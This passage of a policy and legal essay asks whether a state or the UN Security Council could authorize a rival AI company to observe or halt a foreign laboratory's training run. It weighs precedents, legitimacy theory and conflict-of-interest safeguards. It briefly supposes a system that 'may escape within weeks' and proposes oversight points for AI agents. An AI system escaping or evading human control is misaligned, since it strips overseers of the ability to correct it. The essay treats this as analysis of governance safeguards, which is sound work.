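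Annan also mentioned a firm that had just helped restore the elected president of Sierra Leone. This was probably Sandline, a British company that shipped weapons to the president's supporters despite a UN arms embargo. Sandline said the British government had approved. An official inquiry found that no minister had, although Britain's High Commissioner had given the plan some approval without having the authority to do so. Company A would therefore want written approval from someone with the authority to give it.

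### What a state may not contract out

International law names only a few jobs that states must keep for their own officials. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, for example, an officer of the regular armed forces must command each prisoner-of-war camp. In the Montreux Document of 2008, seventeen governments, including those of the United States, China and Britain, restated the existing law on private military companies and left each state to decide what else to contract out. A UN working group later drafted a treaty that would have forbidden states to outsource combat, arrests, espionage and intelligence work, but governments have not adopted it. If they had, X could not have hired A even to observe the training in secret.

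Lawyers who study private military companies, including Lindsey Cameron, also argue that a state may not leave the decision to use force against another state to a private actor. They base this on the UN Charter, which binds states. A state that claims self-defence must judge whether an armed attack has occurred and how much force is necessary, and then report to the Security Council. It cannot meet those duties if a company has made the judgment for it. On this view, a state may still hire a company to help carry out a decision that the state has properly made.

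In cyber operations, it is often hard to separate deciding what to do from doing it. Suppose X has approved a temporary halt, and A's engineers find that they can stop the training only by switching off the data centre's cooling, which may ruin the chips. Going ahead may turn an intrusion into a use of force, though no official has decided to use force. A standing permission to retaliate against anyone who hacks the company would create the same problem. X should therefore forbid destructive methods in advance, or require the engineers to stop and ask before using them.

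Soldiers, like company engineers, make quick decisions that their governments did not foresee, but soldiers are under military command and discipline, while an engineer can resign. American procurement policy similarly reserves the command of military forces and the direction of intelligence operations for government officials, while companies do much of the technical work.

Under guidelines from 2012, the UN may hire private armed guards only as a last resort, when neither the host country, another member state nor the UN itself can provide adequate protection. The guards may protect UN staff, premises and property, which is very different from forcing a government to comply with a resolution.

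Serious misconduct can occur even in unarmed work. The United States recruited its officers for the UN police mission in Bosnia through a company, DynCorp. In 2000 one of those officers, Kathryn Bolkovac, reported that colleagues were involved in sex trafficking, and DynCorp dismissed her. A British employment tribunal ruled in her favor in 2002. Several men were sent home, but none is known to have been prosecuted. The UN supervised the officers, DynCorp employed them and the United States had jurisdiction over them, so each could leave the matter to the others.

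### The strongest mandate for Company A

Suppose the Council wants to halt the training in state Y, and X is willing to act but lacks the engineers. The following mandate combines the best parts of earlier practice.

The resolution would find that the training threatens the peace and would name the laboratory, the data centre and the training run. Resolution 221 similarly named a single tanker, the *Joanna V*, and let Britain detain it if it unloaded its oil at Beira. Naming the target would keep company A from deciding which of its competitors are dangerous.

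The Council would then authorize X and a few other named states, preferably including one not allied with X, to act through contractors under their direction. Britain's use of Veolia supports this arrangement, although the permission for contractors would be more explicit than anything in Resolution 2118. The other states would give the Council a second source of information about what X was doing.

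X would hire A under a written contract after considering other companies. It should follow the example of the OPCW's tender and avoid the mistakes of the 1996 selections. A public opening of bids would alert the laboratory, so the bids could be opened in private with representatives of the other authorized states present. The contract should forbid A to keep or use anything it learns about the laboratory's technology, because A could be tempted to use it to compete with the laboratory. Ekokem's work did not carry this risk because the company did not compete with the Syrian army.

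The mandate would let A observe the training and, if the authorized states then agree, suspend it for a fixed period. A would have to leave the saved copies of the model intact and stay out of every other system. Destroying hardware would need a new resolution. The Somali piracy resolution's limits on methods are a precedent for these restrictions, and the mandate's narrow wording would make a Russian or Chinese veto less likely.

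X's officials would choose the method and approve each step in writing. Permission to observe would not include permission to halt. Any AI agent would have to stop at the same points as A's engineers. The American programme against cybercriminals already requires written approval. In Syria's case, the OPCW's Director-General, not a contractor, identified the weapons that states could remove. An official should sit with the engineers and be able to cut their connection.

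The resolution would order Y to preserve its records. Following the Council's practice in Liberia, it would also bar other states from prosecuting A's staff, but only for approved acts. These provisions are the least certain part of the mandate, because Y might refuse to comply and the Liberian precedent protected personnel sent by governments.

The authorization would expire after ninety days unless the Council voted to renew it. X would report within a day of each intrusion and every two weeks otherwise. These reports would be more frequent than the OPCW's monthly reports to the Council under Resolution 2118, because a company can do a lot of damage to a computer network in a month.

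Experts from outside X and A would examine the evidence before the halt and the records after it. The closest precedent is the OPCW, whose inspectors watched the work on the *Cape Ray* and verified what the commercial plants destroyed. For AI, the Council would have to assemble a team from state testing institutes.

Finally, X and A would pay into a fund before the operation began, so that a hospital using the same data centre would not have to sue a foreign government for damages. The UN Compensation Commission ran a much larger scheme, which paid victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenue. International donors helped pay to destroy Syria's chemicals, and the European Union agreed to use frozen Syrian money as well (Trend 2014). Iraq and Syria were paying for their own wrongs, but Y has broken no clear rule, so space law may be a better model. Under a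 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite does on the ground, even if no one was careless. This covers private launches too.

The laboratory's owners might also claim from the fund. If the outside experts later found that the system had been harmless, the owners would have a good moral case for being repaid the cost of the lost computing time, even though the halt had been lawful. A rule requiring that payment would also give X and A a reason to be careful about raising the alarm.

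### Judging the threat and checking the work

Every part of this mandate has some precedent, but no earlier contractor combined the roles A would have. Veolia did not have to persuade anyone that ingredients for nerve agents were dangerous. The company told the Associated Press (2014) that the chemicals bound for its Texas plant were "standard industrial chemicals", and it handled similar ones every day. Inspectors could weigh what arrived and test what was left. Saybolt's measurements were easier to falsify, but the buyer could measure the oil again when the tanker docked.

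Company A's researchers gave the warning about the laboratory. Its engineers would enter the laboratory's systems, report whether the warning was justified, recommend a halt and carry it out. They would then tell state X that they had touched nothing else. If nobody in X's government understands the evidence, an official's signature on A's recommendation would satisfy the rule that a public authority must decide on coercion, but the real decision would be made by A, a competitor of the laboratory.

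X could separate these roles by having state institutes assess the danger from the raw data, without A's summary, while A did only the technical work. X could also route the engineers' connection through its own computers, record every command, and hire a second company to review the records. But the institutes may depend on AI developers for tools and staff, and a second developer might be just as pleased as A to see the laboratory fail. The records would show whether A had copied a file, but they might not show that one of its engineers had noticed a useful training method and remembered it.

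The halt would be easy to confirm, because the laboratory would complain, but showing that the training had needed to stop would be much harder. The institutes might test the saved model afterwards, if Y let them, but a half-trained system may not yet have the abilities that A feared. X should therefore get its independent assessment before the halt. If the institutes cannot reproduce A's finding from the raw data, X's officials should refuse to approve the halt, even though A might be right.

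## Why a lawful mandate might still lack legitimacy

Suppose a mandate is lawful because state X has passed the necessary statute or the Security Council has adopted a resolution, and Company A does only what its written orders allow. People in state Y could still object to who authorized the action or to the choice of A to carry it out. These objections need different remedies, because A would still be the laboratory's competitor under a better authorizing body, and people in Y would still have no say if a neutral contractor replaced A.

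### What gives an institution the right to rule

An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) gives an influential account of the normative sense. It holds that a legitimate institution has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, and that the people it addresses have a reason to comply that doesn't depend on what a particular rule says. A club member, for example, has that kind of reason to follow club rules she would not have chosen. If a legitimate body told Y to suspend the training, Y would have some reason to obey even if its own experts thought the system harmless.

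The standard is lower than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because progress towards it depends on institutions that are still imperfect. Buchanan and Keohane also reject three simpler tests. The consent of states cannot be enough, since many governments abuse the people they claim to speak for. The consent of democracies means more, but a small democracy can hardly afford to stay out of a body such as the World Trade Organization, so its consent is not entirely free. Giving everyone in the world an equal say would require a global public that does not exist. Their own standard combines five considerations:

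- **Democratic consent:** democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to support the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something people could not get without it, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals.
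- **Openness to checking and revision:** it gives outsiders reliable information, and it can change its goals and the rules about who holds it to account.

These criteria are presumptions, so an institution can fall short on one and still be legitimate, especially if the alternative is grim. Openness is especially important in practice because outsiders can seldom check the other criteria directly. Buchanan and Keohane compare outsiders to a used-car buyer, who may assume the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car. If X refused to let outsiders examine its evidence about the laboratory, people in Y could fairly assume the worst too.

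### Applying the criteria to each grantor

The criteria were meant for global bodies, although Keohane later adapted them to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. They fit a single government less well. X may have fair elections and independent courts, but nobody in Y can vote out the minister who sent A into the laboratory. Closer supervision by X's voters might not help, since many of them would benefit if A beat a foreign competitor. Buchanan and Keohane describe a similar problem at the World Bank, which has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors.

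When state X authorizes a company to act against an AI laboratory in state Y, the people of Y have no vote in X. X can fairly reply that the laboratory may be endangering people all over the world, who have no vote in Y either. If Y may impose a risk on foreigners without asking them, it is hard to see why X may not protect them without asking Y. But Y's failure to represent outsiders is an argument for giving the decision to a body that answers to both sides, not for treating X as the outsiders' representative.

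A coalition includes more of the people at risk than a single state does. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane considered a coalition of established democracies that could authorize a humanitarian intervention after the Security Council had failed to act. Members would have to debate the alternatives beforehand and give independent investigators access afterwards. They still doubted the idea, because Russia and China would probably see the coalition as an alliance against them and might cooperate less on other matters, such as trade and climate change. A coalition against a foreign AI project would look even more suspicious if its members were home to the project's competitors.

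One proposal would let a fragile democracy choose in advance which states may intervene if somebody violently overthrows its government. A country could similarly choose who may help if it loses control of an AI laboratory on its territory. However, a legitimate government could cancel the arrangement at any time, so an AI company could not use it against a government that wants the training to continue.

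According to the same article, the Council is legitimate but badly flawed. It negotiates in secret, no court routinely reviews its decisions, and a permanent member usually faces few consequences for a veto. Secrecy may help the great powers agree, however. The Council has mostly avoided serious abuses in operations it controls, and research on peacekeeping suggests that it does more good than harm. Its failures to stop mass killing in Bosnia and Rwanda count against its integrity, because it claims to protect people from such killing.

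A Council mandate therefore gives Y more reason to comply than an order from X would. But the veto protects the countries where most leading AI projects are, so the Council would probably enforce any limit only against weaker states. Selective enforcement alone is a weak objection to halting one laboratory, just as a speeding driver can't complain much that the police missed other speeding drivers. The objection is stronger if permanent members shield their own developers while voting to stop Y's, because they are then more like police who own a taxi company and stop only its competitors.

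Some lawyers think a permanent member already has a duty not to behave this way. Peters, in *Power, Procedures and Periphery*, discusses Devika Hovell's argument that the Council holds its powers on behalf of the international community, much as a trustee does. On that view, a permanent member that casts a veto out of self-interest breaches a "duty of non-exploitation". No court enforces this duty. The permanent members could still volunteer their own laboratories for the same examination they impose on Y without amending the Charter. That would answer part of the complaint, though any of them could stop cooperating if an examination went badly.

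The Council's standing may also be falling for reasons unrelated to AI. Chesterman (2025) describes Donald Trump's "America First" rhetoric as part of a wider loss of faith in the institutions of global order. Even if the Council has the right to rule, a resolution will do less to persuade governments that no longer believe it does.

### The reverse veto

A permanent member can veto a resolution to end an open-ended mandate, which keeps the mandate in force. David Caron called this the "reverse veto". The member could also stop the Council from narrowing a mandate after a mistake. Kaye (2019), in *The Legitimacy Study*, notes that Caron wanted to eliminate the reverse veto.

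The sanctions the Council imposed on Iraq in August 1990 had no end date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease or lift them, but the United States and Britain could block any resolution to do so. Most of the sanctions stayed in force until May 2003, after those two countries had invaded Iraq and overthrown its government. Many governments that had supported the sanctions in 1990 had no practical way to withdraw that support.

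An end date solves much of this, but it would let an ally of Y end the operation by vetoing the renewal of A's mandate. If the mandate lasts ninety days, as in the model mandate, X could still veto an early recall of A during that time, which is long enough for a company to do permanent damage.

The resolution could instead allow any nine members to end the mandate, even if permanent members objected. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* proposes this kind of vote for cancelling its advance agreements. The Council has already loosened the reverse veto in one area. For years it could remove a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda from its sanctions list only if every member of a committee agreed. In 2009, after the European Union's highest court ruled that a man on the list had been denied a fair hearing, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Since 2011, if the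 ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off unless every committee member agrees to keep it or the full Council decides to keep it.

The halt in Y could end in the same way. An independent examiner would hear the laboratory's case and could recommend restoring its access. The laboratory would then regain access unless the Council voted to continue the halt. At the hearing, the laboratory's owners could also answer A's evidence, which neither an end date nor regular reports to the Council would allow them to do.

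### How far the Libya mandate reached

In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and he had threatened to show its defenders no mercy. The Security Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. Air strikes under this mandate stopped the advance within days, but the campaign lasted until the end of October.

In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that they could not imagine a future for Libya with him in power. France later dropped weapons to rebels despite the Council's arms embargo. France argued that the permission to protect civilians allowed this, but Russia disagreed. The African Union proposed a ceasefire, which the rebels rejected because it left Gaddafi in office. On 20 October a NATO air strike hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled Sirte.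 Rebels captured him, and he died the same day.

NATO's defenders say that civilians would never have been safe while Gaddafi's army could attack them. Critics say that NATO stopped protecting civilians and started helping one side win a civil war. Both can find some support in the resolution's wording. South Africa voted for the resolution and later joined the critics. Because the mandate had no end date, the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed any attempt to stop the campaign. The Council unanimously ended the mandate a week after Gaddafi's death.

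A mandate to "stop the training" in Y could cause the same kind of dispute. If the laboratory restarted from a saved copy of the model the following week, A could argue that it had to delete the copies, and later that it had to lock the researchers out of their own network. Each step would arguably serve the original purpose and would also benefit A. Careful drafting can't avoid a trade-off here. A narrow list of permitted acts would prevent this expansion, but the laboratory might escape the list by moving to another data centre, and the Council might refuse to extend it.

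Overreach can also make later authorizations harder to get. In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence, and Russia's ambassador said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Russia might have vetoed the resolution anyway, because Syria was its ally, but the Libya campaign gave Russia an argument that other governments took seriously.

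### A competitor as the government's agent

Even if the body granting the mandate were perfectly representative, choosing A would be a problem because the company supplied the warning about the laboratory, holds much of the evidence, and would gain customers, investors and time if the laboratory's system never appeared.

American antitrust law has dealt with a much milder case than A switching off a competitor's machines. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board. When non-dentists began whitening teeth for less money, the board sent dozens of letters telling them to stop. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that the board could not claim the state's immunity from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it. The Court said that a proper supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or change it, and not compete in the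 market itself.

A's researchers may be sincere, but people who spend years building one system can easily come to see its risks as manageable and a competitor's work as reckless. A also has more reason to look for danger in the laboratory's work than in its own. The objection would remain even if A were right about the danger. If A is training a similar system, X would be stopping one of two dangerous projects and leaving the other with one less competitor.

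A better-designed mandate could fix much of this. X could use a security firm that doesn't develop AI, pay it a fixed fee, and limit A to handing over its evidence. X could also order A to suspend its own comparable training for as long as the laboratory's was suspended. A might still gain if investors left the laboratory, but it would have much less reason to exaggerate. But X may want A because no independent firm has the skill to halt the training without damaging anything.

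### Whether only officials may do it

Some philosophers would object to authorizing any private firm, even one with no stake in the result. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a privately run prison. It held that imprisonment by a company seeking profit violated the inmates' rights, even if the company treated them exactly as a public prison would.

Dorfman and Harel (2024) argue in *Inherently Public Goods* that private bodies cannot provide certain goods even in principle, and their main examples are criminal punishment and war. On their view, a punishment counts as the state's act only if it is carried out by an official who defers to the state's judgment. A contractor might inflict the same hardship, but it would not be the public's punishment. Halting a foreign laboratory by coercion looks enough like their examples for the argument to apply.

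Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) starts from the Kantian idea that people are free only if nobody rules them by private will. Laws never settle every detail, so whoever carries them out makes some of the decisions. Cordelli argues that when private organizations hold that discretion, citizens are subject to the will of people who cannot decide in everyone's name, even if those people mean well. Her concern would apply to A's engineers whenever they had to choose between two ways of stopping the training.

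In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the American legal scholar Alexander Volokh (2026) reviews both books and finds neither convincing. He objects that critics often treat bad contracts as evidence that contracting itself is wrong. A government can write almost any duty into a contract, and firms that dislike the terms can decline. American courts already give inmates of private prisons the same constitutional rights as inmates of public ones. Volokh also thinks the Israeli judges assumed that officials serve the public and companies serve themselves, though an official may care only about a salary and a contractor may care about doing the job well.

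The philosopher Cécile Fabre reached a similar conclusion about soldiers in *In Defence of Mercenarism* (2010). She argues that people may generally sell their services to the side fighting a just war, and that wanting the money does not make an otherwise justified act wrong. James Pattison is more cautious in *The Morality of Private War* (2014). He generally prefers regular soldiers, partly because governments can use contractors to avoid democratic scrutiny, but he accepts that private force may be justified when it would do enough good.

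X could try to satisfy both sides by making A's engineers temporary officials. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including one from Meta and one from OpenAI. Engineers under oath and military discipline would come much closer to what Dorfman and Harel require. But they might still own shares in A and expect to return to it, so the commission would change their status without removing their conflict of interest. Hiring a security firm with no stake in AI would remove that conflict, but the work would still be done by people who aren't officials.

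The argument about status also matters less to people in Y than to people in X. Dorfman and Harel want officials to act in the name of the citizens they serve, which is a good reason for X's citizens to keep this work out of private hands. But an officer from X does not act in the name of anyone in Y either. The laboratory's owners would care more about whether someone impartial had examined the evidence and whether they would be compensated for a mistake. Fabre's and Pattison's concerns about control and results are more relevant here, since both affect people in Y whoever employs the engineers.

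### When officials cannot check the company's claims

Close public control answers much of the objection to private agents if officials understand what they are controlling. When an official can see why a command is necessary and can refuse it, the engineer who types it has little discretion. But an official who cannot follow the company's explanation is deferring to the company, whereas Dorfman and Harel require the company to defer to the official. Volokh's contractual remedy also fails in that case, because the authorizing body can't enforce a term such as "halt only if the system is dangerous" if only the company can tell whether the system is dangerous.

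Governments can supervise companies that know more than they do. Drug regulators, for example, rely heavily on trials that manufacturers pay for. But a drug manufacturer is seeking approval for its own product, and the regulator can withhold it until the data are good enough. The AI company would be supplying evidence against someone else's product, and the state or Security Council might have only days to decide.

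X could test A's judgment without understanding all of A's methods. It could give A's researchers anonymized records of several training runs, including one of A's own and some that experts consider harmless, and ask which runs were dangerous. If they flagged half the harmless runs, or missed the same warning signs in their own company's run, X should not trust their warning about Y. X could also make A predict in writing how the laboratory's existing models would behave in particular tests, then have someone else run them.

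Success would show that A's researchers can recognize known dangers. It would be weaker evidence that they can recognize a danger nobody has seen before, and the worst case might be of that kind. No contract can supply outside expertise if only the competing companies have the knowledge. Governments could train and pay their own experts, but they would need to start years before the emergency.

### If the Council is blocked

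These objections are easiest to accept when there is time to meet them. Suppose testing institutes in several countries agree that the laboratory's system may escape within weeks. Y refuses to stop the training, and one of its allies vetoes every resolution. X could rely on its own law and perhaps plead necessity, but it would have no Council mandate. If X waited for full legitimacy, the training might finish first.

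The Council's record supports this argument. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, blames the veto for the Council's failure to act collectively when Syria's government gassed its own people and when Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya in 2017. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* estimates that the Council's inaction in Rwanda contributed to between 500,000 and 800,000 deaths. In 1999, NATO intervened in Kosovo without waiting for the Council. An uncontrollable AI system might kill far more people, and the mistake might be impossible to correct. Buchanan and Keohane themselves allow lower standards when the alternative is bad enough.

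They argue that if the Council repeatedly fails to protect people, obstructs others who would, and shows little prospect of reform, governments may try to build a better institution, provided it has a reasonable chance of working and the attempt does not risk too much harm. They do not conclude that a state may then do as it likes. Their argument would support a new body that could judge AI emergencies, but it gives much weaker support to X sending A into Y next week. Their cases, such as Kosovo, also involve harm that outsiders can already see.

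A rule that lets anyone act in an emergency also leaves the decision to whoever is most alarmed. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Suppose an AI laboratory is harmless, but each of ten governments has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that somebody must stop it. If they judge independently and any of them may act alone, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

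The veto produces the opposite error, blocking action against a laboratory that really is dangerous. If each of the five permanent members independently has a 20 percent chance of wrongly blocking action, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. A rule between the two would do far better. If at least three of the ten governments had to agree, the chance of attacking the harmless laboratory would fall to about 1 percent. If each government had an 80 percent chance of recognizing a real danger, at least three would almost certainly agree to act.

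The percentages are invented, and the result depends on the governments judging separately. If all ten relied on A's evidence, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and requiring three of them to agree would add little. So independent evidence matters at least as much in an emergency as when there is more time. Agreement among three governments would make X's claim of an emergency much easier to believe, but it would not have the Council's legal authority.

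A's possible actions also differ greatly in the harm they could do. If X observes a harmless training run, or suspends it for a month and pays for the delay, the damage may be tolerable. If X destroys the hardware, nobody can undo the mistake. The argument from emergency can therefore justify a short, reversible halt, based on independent evidence, in many cases where it can't justify destruction. But even a brief halt might provoke Y to retaliate, and between nuclear powers that could be the greater danger. X should first try anything slower that still has time to work, including an offer to stop A's training if Y stops the laboratory's.

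X can still fix some of these problems quickly. It can hand its evidence to outside examiners, set an end date, suspend A's competing work and promise compensation. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* would require interveners to commit in advance to an independent inquiry into both the results and the credibility of the original warning. X could make that commitment quickly too, but it could not give people in Y a vote over its decision or remove the veto, which each permanent member would have to agree to give up.

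If X goes ahead anyway, it may be doing the right thing without having the right to rule Y. In that case people in Y would still have no duty to treat X's orders as binding, and X should answer to the inquiry even if the halt worked.
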